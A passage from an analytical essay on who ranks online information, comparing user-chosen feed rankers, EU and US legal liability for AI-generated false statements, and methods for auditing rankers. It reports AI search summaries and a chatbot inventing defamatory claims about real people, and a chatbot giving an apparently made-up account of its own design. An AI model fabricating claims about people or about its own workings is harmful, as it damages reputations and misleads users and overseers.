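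The line between procedural rules and judgments about content isn't always clear. A law that requires "reliable" news sources to rank higher sounds procedural, but someone has to decide which sources are reliable. A law also covers only one country, while a ranker may serve a hundred. The French parliament can authorize rules for France, but it has no more right than Meta to decide what Brazilians see.

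### Rankers that users choose

Francis Fukuyama's proposal for middleware is meant to avoid the question by ensuring that nobody ranks information for everyone. In the version he and colleagues at Stanford put forward in 2020 and 2021, a platform would still store and deliver posts, but each user would choose an outside ranker to order them. Fukuyama expected the government would have to make platforms cooperate and perhaps share their advertising revenue, since rankers need an income.

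One argument for the proposal is that choosing a ranker for oneself is much closer to real consent than accepting a default. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* defends this choice as "freedom of attention," which it treats as part of the freedom of association. On that view, software that composes a person's feed should work for that person, as an agent would.

A ranker with 2% of the users also has little power over the rest, so it needs much less justification. A church can run a feed on Catholic principles without claiming any authority over atheists, who can choose another feed. This answers Estlund's objection better than any test of accuracy could.

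Bluesky, a social network that had about 40 million users in October 2025 and more than a million daily users, already works this way. Anyone can build a feed, and users pin the ones they like next to Bluesky's own. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the feed's operator, whose software returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no limits on what the list contains. One popular feed favors people who rarely post. Graze, a service that lets people make feeds without writing code, hosts thousands of them, many with tens of thousands of users.

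Personalized feeds are harder to build. Paper Skygest shows each user posts about research from the accounts they follow. Greenwood and Garg believe it was the first personalized feed that academics had run at scale on a major platform. Between March and September 2025, an average of 1,029 people used it each day, roughly one in a thousand of Bluesky's daily users. About half of the people who got past the consent notices rarely returned after the first week, but most of the others were still using it almost as often four months later. That is a good result for a specialist feed with no advertising, but it also shows that a ranker has to offer people a lot before they will seek it out.

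Most people keep a platform's default settings. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had started on For You, the default. If the same happens with middleware, the platform's own ranker will keep most of its power, and outside rankers will mainly serve people who were already careful about their information. A platform could make new users choose a ranker from a list, but somebody would still have to decide the order of the list.

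**Privacy.** The operator of a Bluesky feed learns who opened it and when, but needs little other data because Bluesky's posts are public. A ranker for Facebook would also have to read posts that people shared only with friends. The legal scholar Daphne Keller pointed out in 2021 that a user can agree to this, but her friends haven't agreed to let a company she picked read their posts. The platform could run the outside ranker on its own computers and block it from sending data out. This would help protect privacy, but it would also give the platform more control over its competitors.

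**Self-sorting.** The experiment by Burton and colleagues suggests that people may choose rankers that tell them what they want to hear, even if those rankers misinform them. Fukuyama accepts that some people will choose feeds full of conspiracy theories. He thinks a free society has to tolerate that, and he worries more about concentrated power. Participants in an experiment on Bluesky enjoyed a less toxic feed more than one ranked by engagement, which is some evidence that people don't always choose badly, although they had not picked the feed themselves.

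The objection about defaults seems the most serious. As long as most people never choose a ranker, whoever sets the default still ranks information for most of the population, and that default needs the approval of a legislature or an assembly as much as a single ranker would.

### One mistake or five

User choice could also protect people from making the same mistake together. Suppose a single ranker serves everyone and misjudges 5% of stories, putting a false version at the top. Everyone is then misled together on 5% of stories. Now suppose five rankers serve a fifth of the population each, with the same error rate, and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five misjudge a story is:

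0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003

That is about three stories in ten million. But if all five rankers run on the same underlying model, that model may cause most of their mistakes. The last row of the table assumes that it causes four-fifths of each ranker's errors.

| | Everyone misled | Most people misled | At least some people misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranker | 5% | 5% | 5% |
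| Five independent rankers | 0.00003% | 0.12% | 22.6% |
| Five rankers on a shared model | 4% | 4% | 8.9% |

The average person is misled on 5% of stories in every row, so independent rankers don't directly make anyone better informed. They also mislead somebody about nearly a quarter of all stories. But because they disagree, when one ranker is wrong, four-fifths of the population have usually seen a better version and can point out the mistake. With a shared model, there is nobody who has seen a better version for 4% of stories.

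A strong default has a similar effect. If 96% of people stay with one ranker and 1% use each of the other four, at least 96% of the population is misled together on 5% of stories, even if the five companies share nothing.

Real rankers probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. Yang and Menczer's results on news outlets suggest that models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so a choice of five brands doesn't guarantee five independent rankers. Researchers could test for independence by giving all five the same 10,000 carefully checked stories. If the rankers were independent, there would almost certainly be no story that all five got wrong, whereas the rankers in the last row would all get the same 400 or so wrong.

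## Who answers for mistakes, and how can outsiders find them?

Even a ranker that people have good reason to accept will make mistakes. An AI assistant might wrongly tell readers that the Eastgate water company has a fraud conviction. A feed might bury the accurate post about lead in the taps, or put the company's false reassurance at the top. These mistakes harm different people, some of whom have much better remedies than others.

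| Mistake | Who it harms | Who can notice it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes a false statement | The person or company it describes, and readers who believe it | The subject, if someone happens to run the right search | A court order or damages |
| The system moves an accurate post down | The author, and readers who needed the post | The author, if the platform gives notice | In the EU, a complaint and outside review |
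| The system moves a misleading post up | Readers, and anyone affected by what they do next | Hardly anyone | Duties that a regulator enforces |

### When the AI makes a false statement

In August 2026 a colleague told a German doctor what Google showed for his name and "Freistellung", meaning suspension from work. Google's AI Mode was showing claims that his employer had suspended him, that he had a criminal conviction, and that he had been through several employment cases. These claims were all about a different former professor. Google declined to act on the doctor's complaint, and a letter from his lawyer didn't help. The regional court in Aachen then banned the answers in a preliminary ruling, as Pfitzer reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026). The doctor might never have found out without his colleague, because the answer appeared only to people who ran the search.

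Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, used to require Google to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. The judges reasoned that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, and that a general duty to check those pages could put search engines out of business.

On May 28, 2026, the regional court in Munich refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews. Two publishing companies had sued because Google's summaries linked them to subscription scams. LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they answered the search with a "yes" and continued in their own words, under their own headings. More importantly, the summaries made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first page cited didn't mention the publishers at all. The judges added that if Google weren't responsible,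 the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the other websites had never made those claims.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that people who make a false statement are responsible for it even if readers could disprove it. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

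The court left open whether Google has to check a summary only after someone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form. The publishers lost on two points, including a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, which they hadn't shown to be false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

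The publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, but they won no damages, only an order against repeating the statements, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The order came 128 days after the first summary in the case. Google said it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), but no appeal decision seems to have appeared. The Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in a different case. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that a court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. In September 2025, before the Munich ruling, a Hamburg court had also applied personality rights to something a chatbot made up.

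### The American cases

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from many lawsuits over information that someone else provided. That normally covers a search engine's links, but it may not cover an answer that the company's own software wrote. In an article that Spill reposted as *Large Libel Models ruling in Germany allowing liability against Google AI*, the law professor Eugene Volokh thinks Google could be liable for its AI's statements, though it wouldn't be for its search results.

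A federal judge in California made a similar distinction in March 2026. Investors had sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook, alleging that Meta's AI tools wrote some of the text and made some of the images. The judge ruled that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from that claim, as *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge dismissed the case in June on the unrelated ground that federal securities law blocked claims of this kind under state law.

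No court has explicitly extended Section 230 to AI-generated text, according to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. A lawyer for the activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google, wrote the article, so she has a stake in the question. But Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), Starbuck lists 22 statements that Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including that he had committed sexual assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that they are true. The judge let the case continue, but Starbuck will have to prove "actual malice", because both sides treat him as a public figure. He must show that the people responsible at Google, and not just its AI model, knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. He wrote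 to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements, which may help him show that someone there knew about the problem.

Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statements about itself, including that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately engineered a bias against people like him. The chatbot may have made up these statements too. The judge accepted them only as possibilities, which is all Delaware law requires at this stage. Starbuck can now demand internal records from Google, which could show what happened.

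Google pointed to *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it hadn't been negligent. The Munich judges, by contrast, saw nothing in the summaries to suggest they were unreliable. A warning may protect a company in an American court, but it doesn't protect the subject of a false statement unless readers take it seriously, and most people would use an assistant only if they expected to believe it.

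A business may be able to prove its losses more easily than a person can. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google and puts its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline.

All these lawsuits concern false statements about a particular person or company. If an assistant tells a parent that Eastgate's water is safe for a baby when it contains lead, it hasn't defamed anyone. The family could sue for negligence, but American courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and an appeals court ruled that its publisher had no duty to check the facts. Putnam hadn't written the book, though, so the ruling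 may not protect a company whose software writes the answer.

### When an accurate post moves down

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, gives authors some rights when a platform demotes their posts. Suppose Eastgate is in an EU country, and a small newspaper, the *Eastgate Gazette*, publishes an accurate story about the lead. Facebook's software wrongly classifies the story as health misinformation that breaks Facebook's rules, and ranks it lower.

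Facebook has to send the *Gazette* a statement of reasons by the day the demotion starts. The statement has to identify the rule, give the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automation. The *Gazette* then has at least six months to complain to Facebook free of charge, and Facebook can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software.

If the complaint fails, the *Gazette* can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. It charges the newspaper little or nothing, and Facebook pays the fees if it loses. But the decision isn't binding, so if Facebook ignores it, the *Gazette* has to go to court.

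People complain to the platform itself far more often than they go to an outside body. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has reported that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems over two years, and that the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is very roughly one outside review for every 20,000 internal complaints. These figures cover all kinds of moderation, including removals and account suspensions, so they don't show how demoted publishers fare.

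The number of decisions a platform reverses after complaints doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a platform demotes 10,000 posts, receives complaints about 1,000 of them, and reverses 300 of those decisions. Its error rate is 3% if all the decisions nobody challenged were right, but 30% if they were wrong as often as the challenged ones. A regulator could estimate the error rate by having people review a random sample of the 9,000 unchallenged decisions.

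A reversal may also come too late. If the *Gazette* wins after three months, Facebook can restore the story's place in the ranking, but few people will read a three-month-old story. The reversal won't help parents who would have stopped using the tap water in the first week, and most of them won't know they missed the story.

The *Gazette* can only complain about a demotion it knows about. In October 2023, the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić learned that other people had trouble finding his account in X's search. He sued X, and in July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the DSA by not properly explaining the restriction. Mekić specializes in law and technology, and someone without his training might have assumed that people had lost interest.

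These rights have a bigger gap when a platform ranks posts by quality. A platform has to give reasons when it demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its rules, but probably not when a post gets a low ranking score. Suppose Facebook made quality part of its ordinary ranking score, gave the *Gazette*'s story 0.3, and placed it below stories that scored 0.6. It could bury the story without notifying the newspaper or giving it a decision to challenge.

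The DSA does require platforms to explain the main factors in their ranking, and the largest ones must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In Germany, consumer associations can sue over these duties, and one case reached an appeal court in Bavaria (OLG Bamberg, 2026). Knowing the main factors would help the *Gazette* guess why its story did badly, but it wouldn't reveal the story's score.

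### When a misleading post moves up

Suppose the water company's false reassurance would reach 100,000 people in a newest-first feed, but a ranker shows it to 180,000. The ranker has misled more people, but no individual reader can show that it misled them. Each of the 180,000 had about a 56% chance (100,000/180,000) of seeing the post anyway, so the chance that they saw it because of the ranker is about 44%. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm, and 44% falls short of that standard.

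Each reader's loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. If the post persuades all 80,000 extra readers to buy a useless €10 water filter, they would lose €800,000 in total but only €10 each. Readers who still believe the post don't know they have anything to complain about.

American law adds another obstacle. The California judge who let the case against Meta over AI-written advertisements go forward dismissed a companion case over similar scams the same day. The plaintiffs in the companion case argued that Meta's algorithm had amplified the advertisements, but he ruled that Section 230 covers amplification. He considered Meta's tools neutral because the scammers had written the content. A ranker that deliberately scores posts for quality might seem less neutral, but the company could still argue that someone else wrote the posts.

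The DSA deals with this mistake through duties that apply to the whole system. Each year the largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services create, such as harm to public health or elections, and consider how their ranking contributes. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. A regulator can examine whether misleading posts regularly reach more people than they would under another ranking, and whether the company did anything about it, without having to find the reader who bought the filter.

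The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. In January 2026 it extended the case to examine how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. But these duties are vague. A platform can report a risk, make a small change and call that a reasonable step, and a regulator will struggle to disagree without good evidence about what the ranker does.

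### Four ways to check a ranker

**Published code and data.** Outsiders can use published code to find rules that a company hasn't advertised, as they did with the weights in X's feed. If the company also publishes data, they can look for patterns. DiResta and Indicator's staff, for example, worked out how many Community Notes came from X's own accounts. But outsiders can't tell from code alone why the *Gazette*'s story got a low score if a model calculated that score from readers' private history.

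**Access for researchers.** The DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study risks in the EU. This might include logs of which posts the ranker evaluated but did not show, which outsiders cannot otherwise see. These logs are probably the best way to find accurate posts that never reached an audience.

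Researchers have to know what to ask for, though, and a platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The process can also take months. Some platforms have resisted even the simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for violations involving its verification checkmarks and advertising records. The Commission didn't have to decide whether X's ranking was good or bad to impose the fine.

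**Participatory audits.** Volunteers can record what a platform shows them and send it to researchers without the company's help. In 2021, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published the results of a project in which 37,380 people installed an extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. Of the 3,362 reports they sent, 71% were about videos YouTube had recommended. But people tend to report what annoys them, so researchers can't use the reports to estimate what share of all recommendations were bad. Someone who believes a false video also has no reason to report it.

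Recording everything automatically avoids that problem but can still miss rare mistakes. If 1,000 volunteers recorded 20 searches a day for a month, researchers would have 600,000 searches, and probably none would combine the German doctor's name with the word "Freistellung". Volunteers can also record only what reaches their screens, so they are unlikely to find posts that the ranker hid from everyone.

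When a platform introduces a new ranker, it can keep the old one for a small, randomly chosen comparison group. If misleading posts make up 2.0% of that group's feeds and 2.6% of everyone else's, the new ranker is the likely cause. Twitter kept such a group on its newest-first feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Years later, the company's researchers used this group of nearly two million daily users to study political amplification. They found that the ranked feed amplified mainstream right-wing parties more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries, but they couldn't explain why.

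A comparison group can reveal a bias in the ranker that is too small for any reader to notice, including one that promotes misleading posts. It can't identify individual mistakes, and someone still has to judge which posts are misleading. It also misses changes in what people write. The company has the most control over this method, since it can end the experiment or keep the results private. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the company to keep the group for a year and publish the results.

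Outside researchers can run smaller experiments themselves, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds. But they can only compare rankings that users can choose or that a browser extension can imitate, and they can't restore a ranking that the company has deleted.

### Can anyone repeat the decision?

A person whose note failed on Community Notes can recompute the decision from public data, and a result that differed from X's would be suspicious. A matching result wouldn't show that the decision was right, because X could apply its formula perfectly to the notes about the Los Angeles vote count and still publish none of the accurate ones. But people can see that the raters were deadlocked and argue about whether the formula should let a deadlock keep an accurate note from being published.

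A language model's decision about a post is much harder to repeat. An outsider would need the exact model, its instructions, its settings, and every page it read. The company may keep all of these private and may replace the model a few weeks later. If the model searched the web, the pages may have changed too.

Language models also often choose their words with some randomness, so even a perfect copy may give a different answer. Suppose a model would call a borderline post false 60% of the time and true 40% of the time. The chance that a second run agrees with the first is:

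0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

An outsider would therefore get a different verdict 48% of the time even if the company had done nothing wrong. A mismatch is weak evidence of wrongdoing here, though it would be suspicious in Community Notes. Asking the model to explain the original verdict doesn't solve this, because it may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the decision. Similarly, Google's AI gave Starbuck an account of its own design that may be fiction.

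Companies could make such decisions much easier to check by using a model that anyone can download, turning off the randomness, and saving the instructions and pages used for each verdict. The *Gazette* could then see whether the model had misread its story or had relied on the water company's press release. Saving these records for 100 million posts a day might cost too much, but a company could save them for the posts it demotes most heavily.

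Auditors can test a language model with invented posts. They could submit a thousand true statements twice, once under the name of a well-known newspaper and once under an anonymous account, and measure how much the scores change. They could do the same with the names of the two political parties. This is an advantage over Community Notes, whose contributors would remember a note if asked to rate it a second time. But auditors would need access to the company's actual scoring system, including its hidden instructions, because a public chatbot built on the same model may behave differently.

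### Why heavy liability could make ranking worse

After the Munich ruling, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that companies should be responsible for what their chatbots write. It seems fair that a company that writes an answer and earns money from it should pay when the answer harms someone. But a company can avoid making false statements by also making fewer useful ones.

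Suppose an AI system is 95% sure that an online shop is a scam. Suppose also that a warning would save 20 people €100 each if it is true, but would cost the shop €5,000 if it is false, and that the shop would then sue for that amount.

Expected benefit to shoppers = 0.95 × 20 × €100 = €1,900

Expected harm to the shop = 0.05 × €5,000 = €250

The warning is worth showing, but the company that runs the AI pays the €250 and gets little of the €1,900. Leaving the warning out costs the company almost nothing, because shoppers don't sue over warnings they never saw. It is safest for the company to answer that "experiences vary", which would give readers true but blander information.

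Making platforms liable for how they rank posts could have a similar effect. If a platform had to pay whenever it promoted something false, it would favor big newspapers, which check their stories and can help defend them, over anonymous accounts. In Eastgate, it would promote the water company's statement and bury the account that was right about the lead. That account couldn't sue for being buried, so the law would punish the platform for promoting a false post but not for burying a true one.

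Before Section 230, an online service could reduce its legal risk by making no effort to improve quality. In 1991 a court ruled that CompuServe wasn't responsible for defamation in a forum it didn't screen. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which did remove offensive posts, was legally the publisher of what remained. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this incentive. A law that made platforms liable only if they ranked by quality would bring it back and favor engagement-based ranking.

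Google told the Munich court that liability might make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that the company had offered no evidence for this. Techdirt says Google might withdraw AI Overviews from Germany. If it did, users would still have ordinary links, which left false stories unchallenged less often than the summaries did in NPR's test.

The Munich case also shows that a company can respond to a complaint without removing the topic from its summaries. Google's later summaries warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company in a similar context. This protects the publisher better than removing the topic would, and it still warns people about the other company.

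The judges thought Google could at least compare each summary with the pages it came from. This check would catch the invented link between the publishers and the scams, and it takes far less work than investigating every claim, though it would miss false claims that appear on the pages themselves. A court could make a company fully liable for claims that none of its sources support, but require it to act on errors copied from a source only after someone complains. The company would then have less reason to drop a well-sourced warning about a scam.
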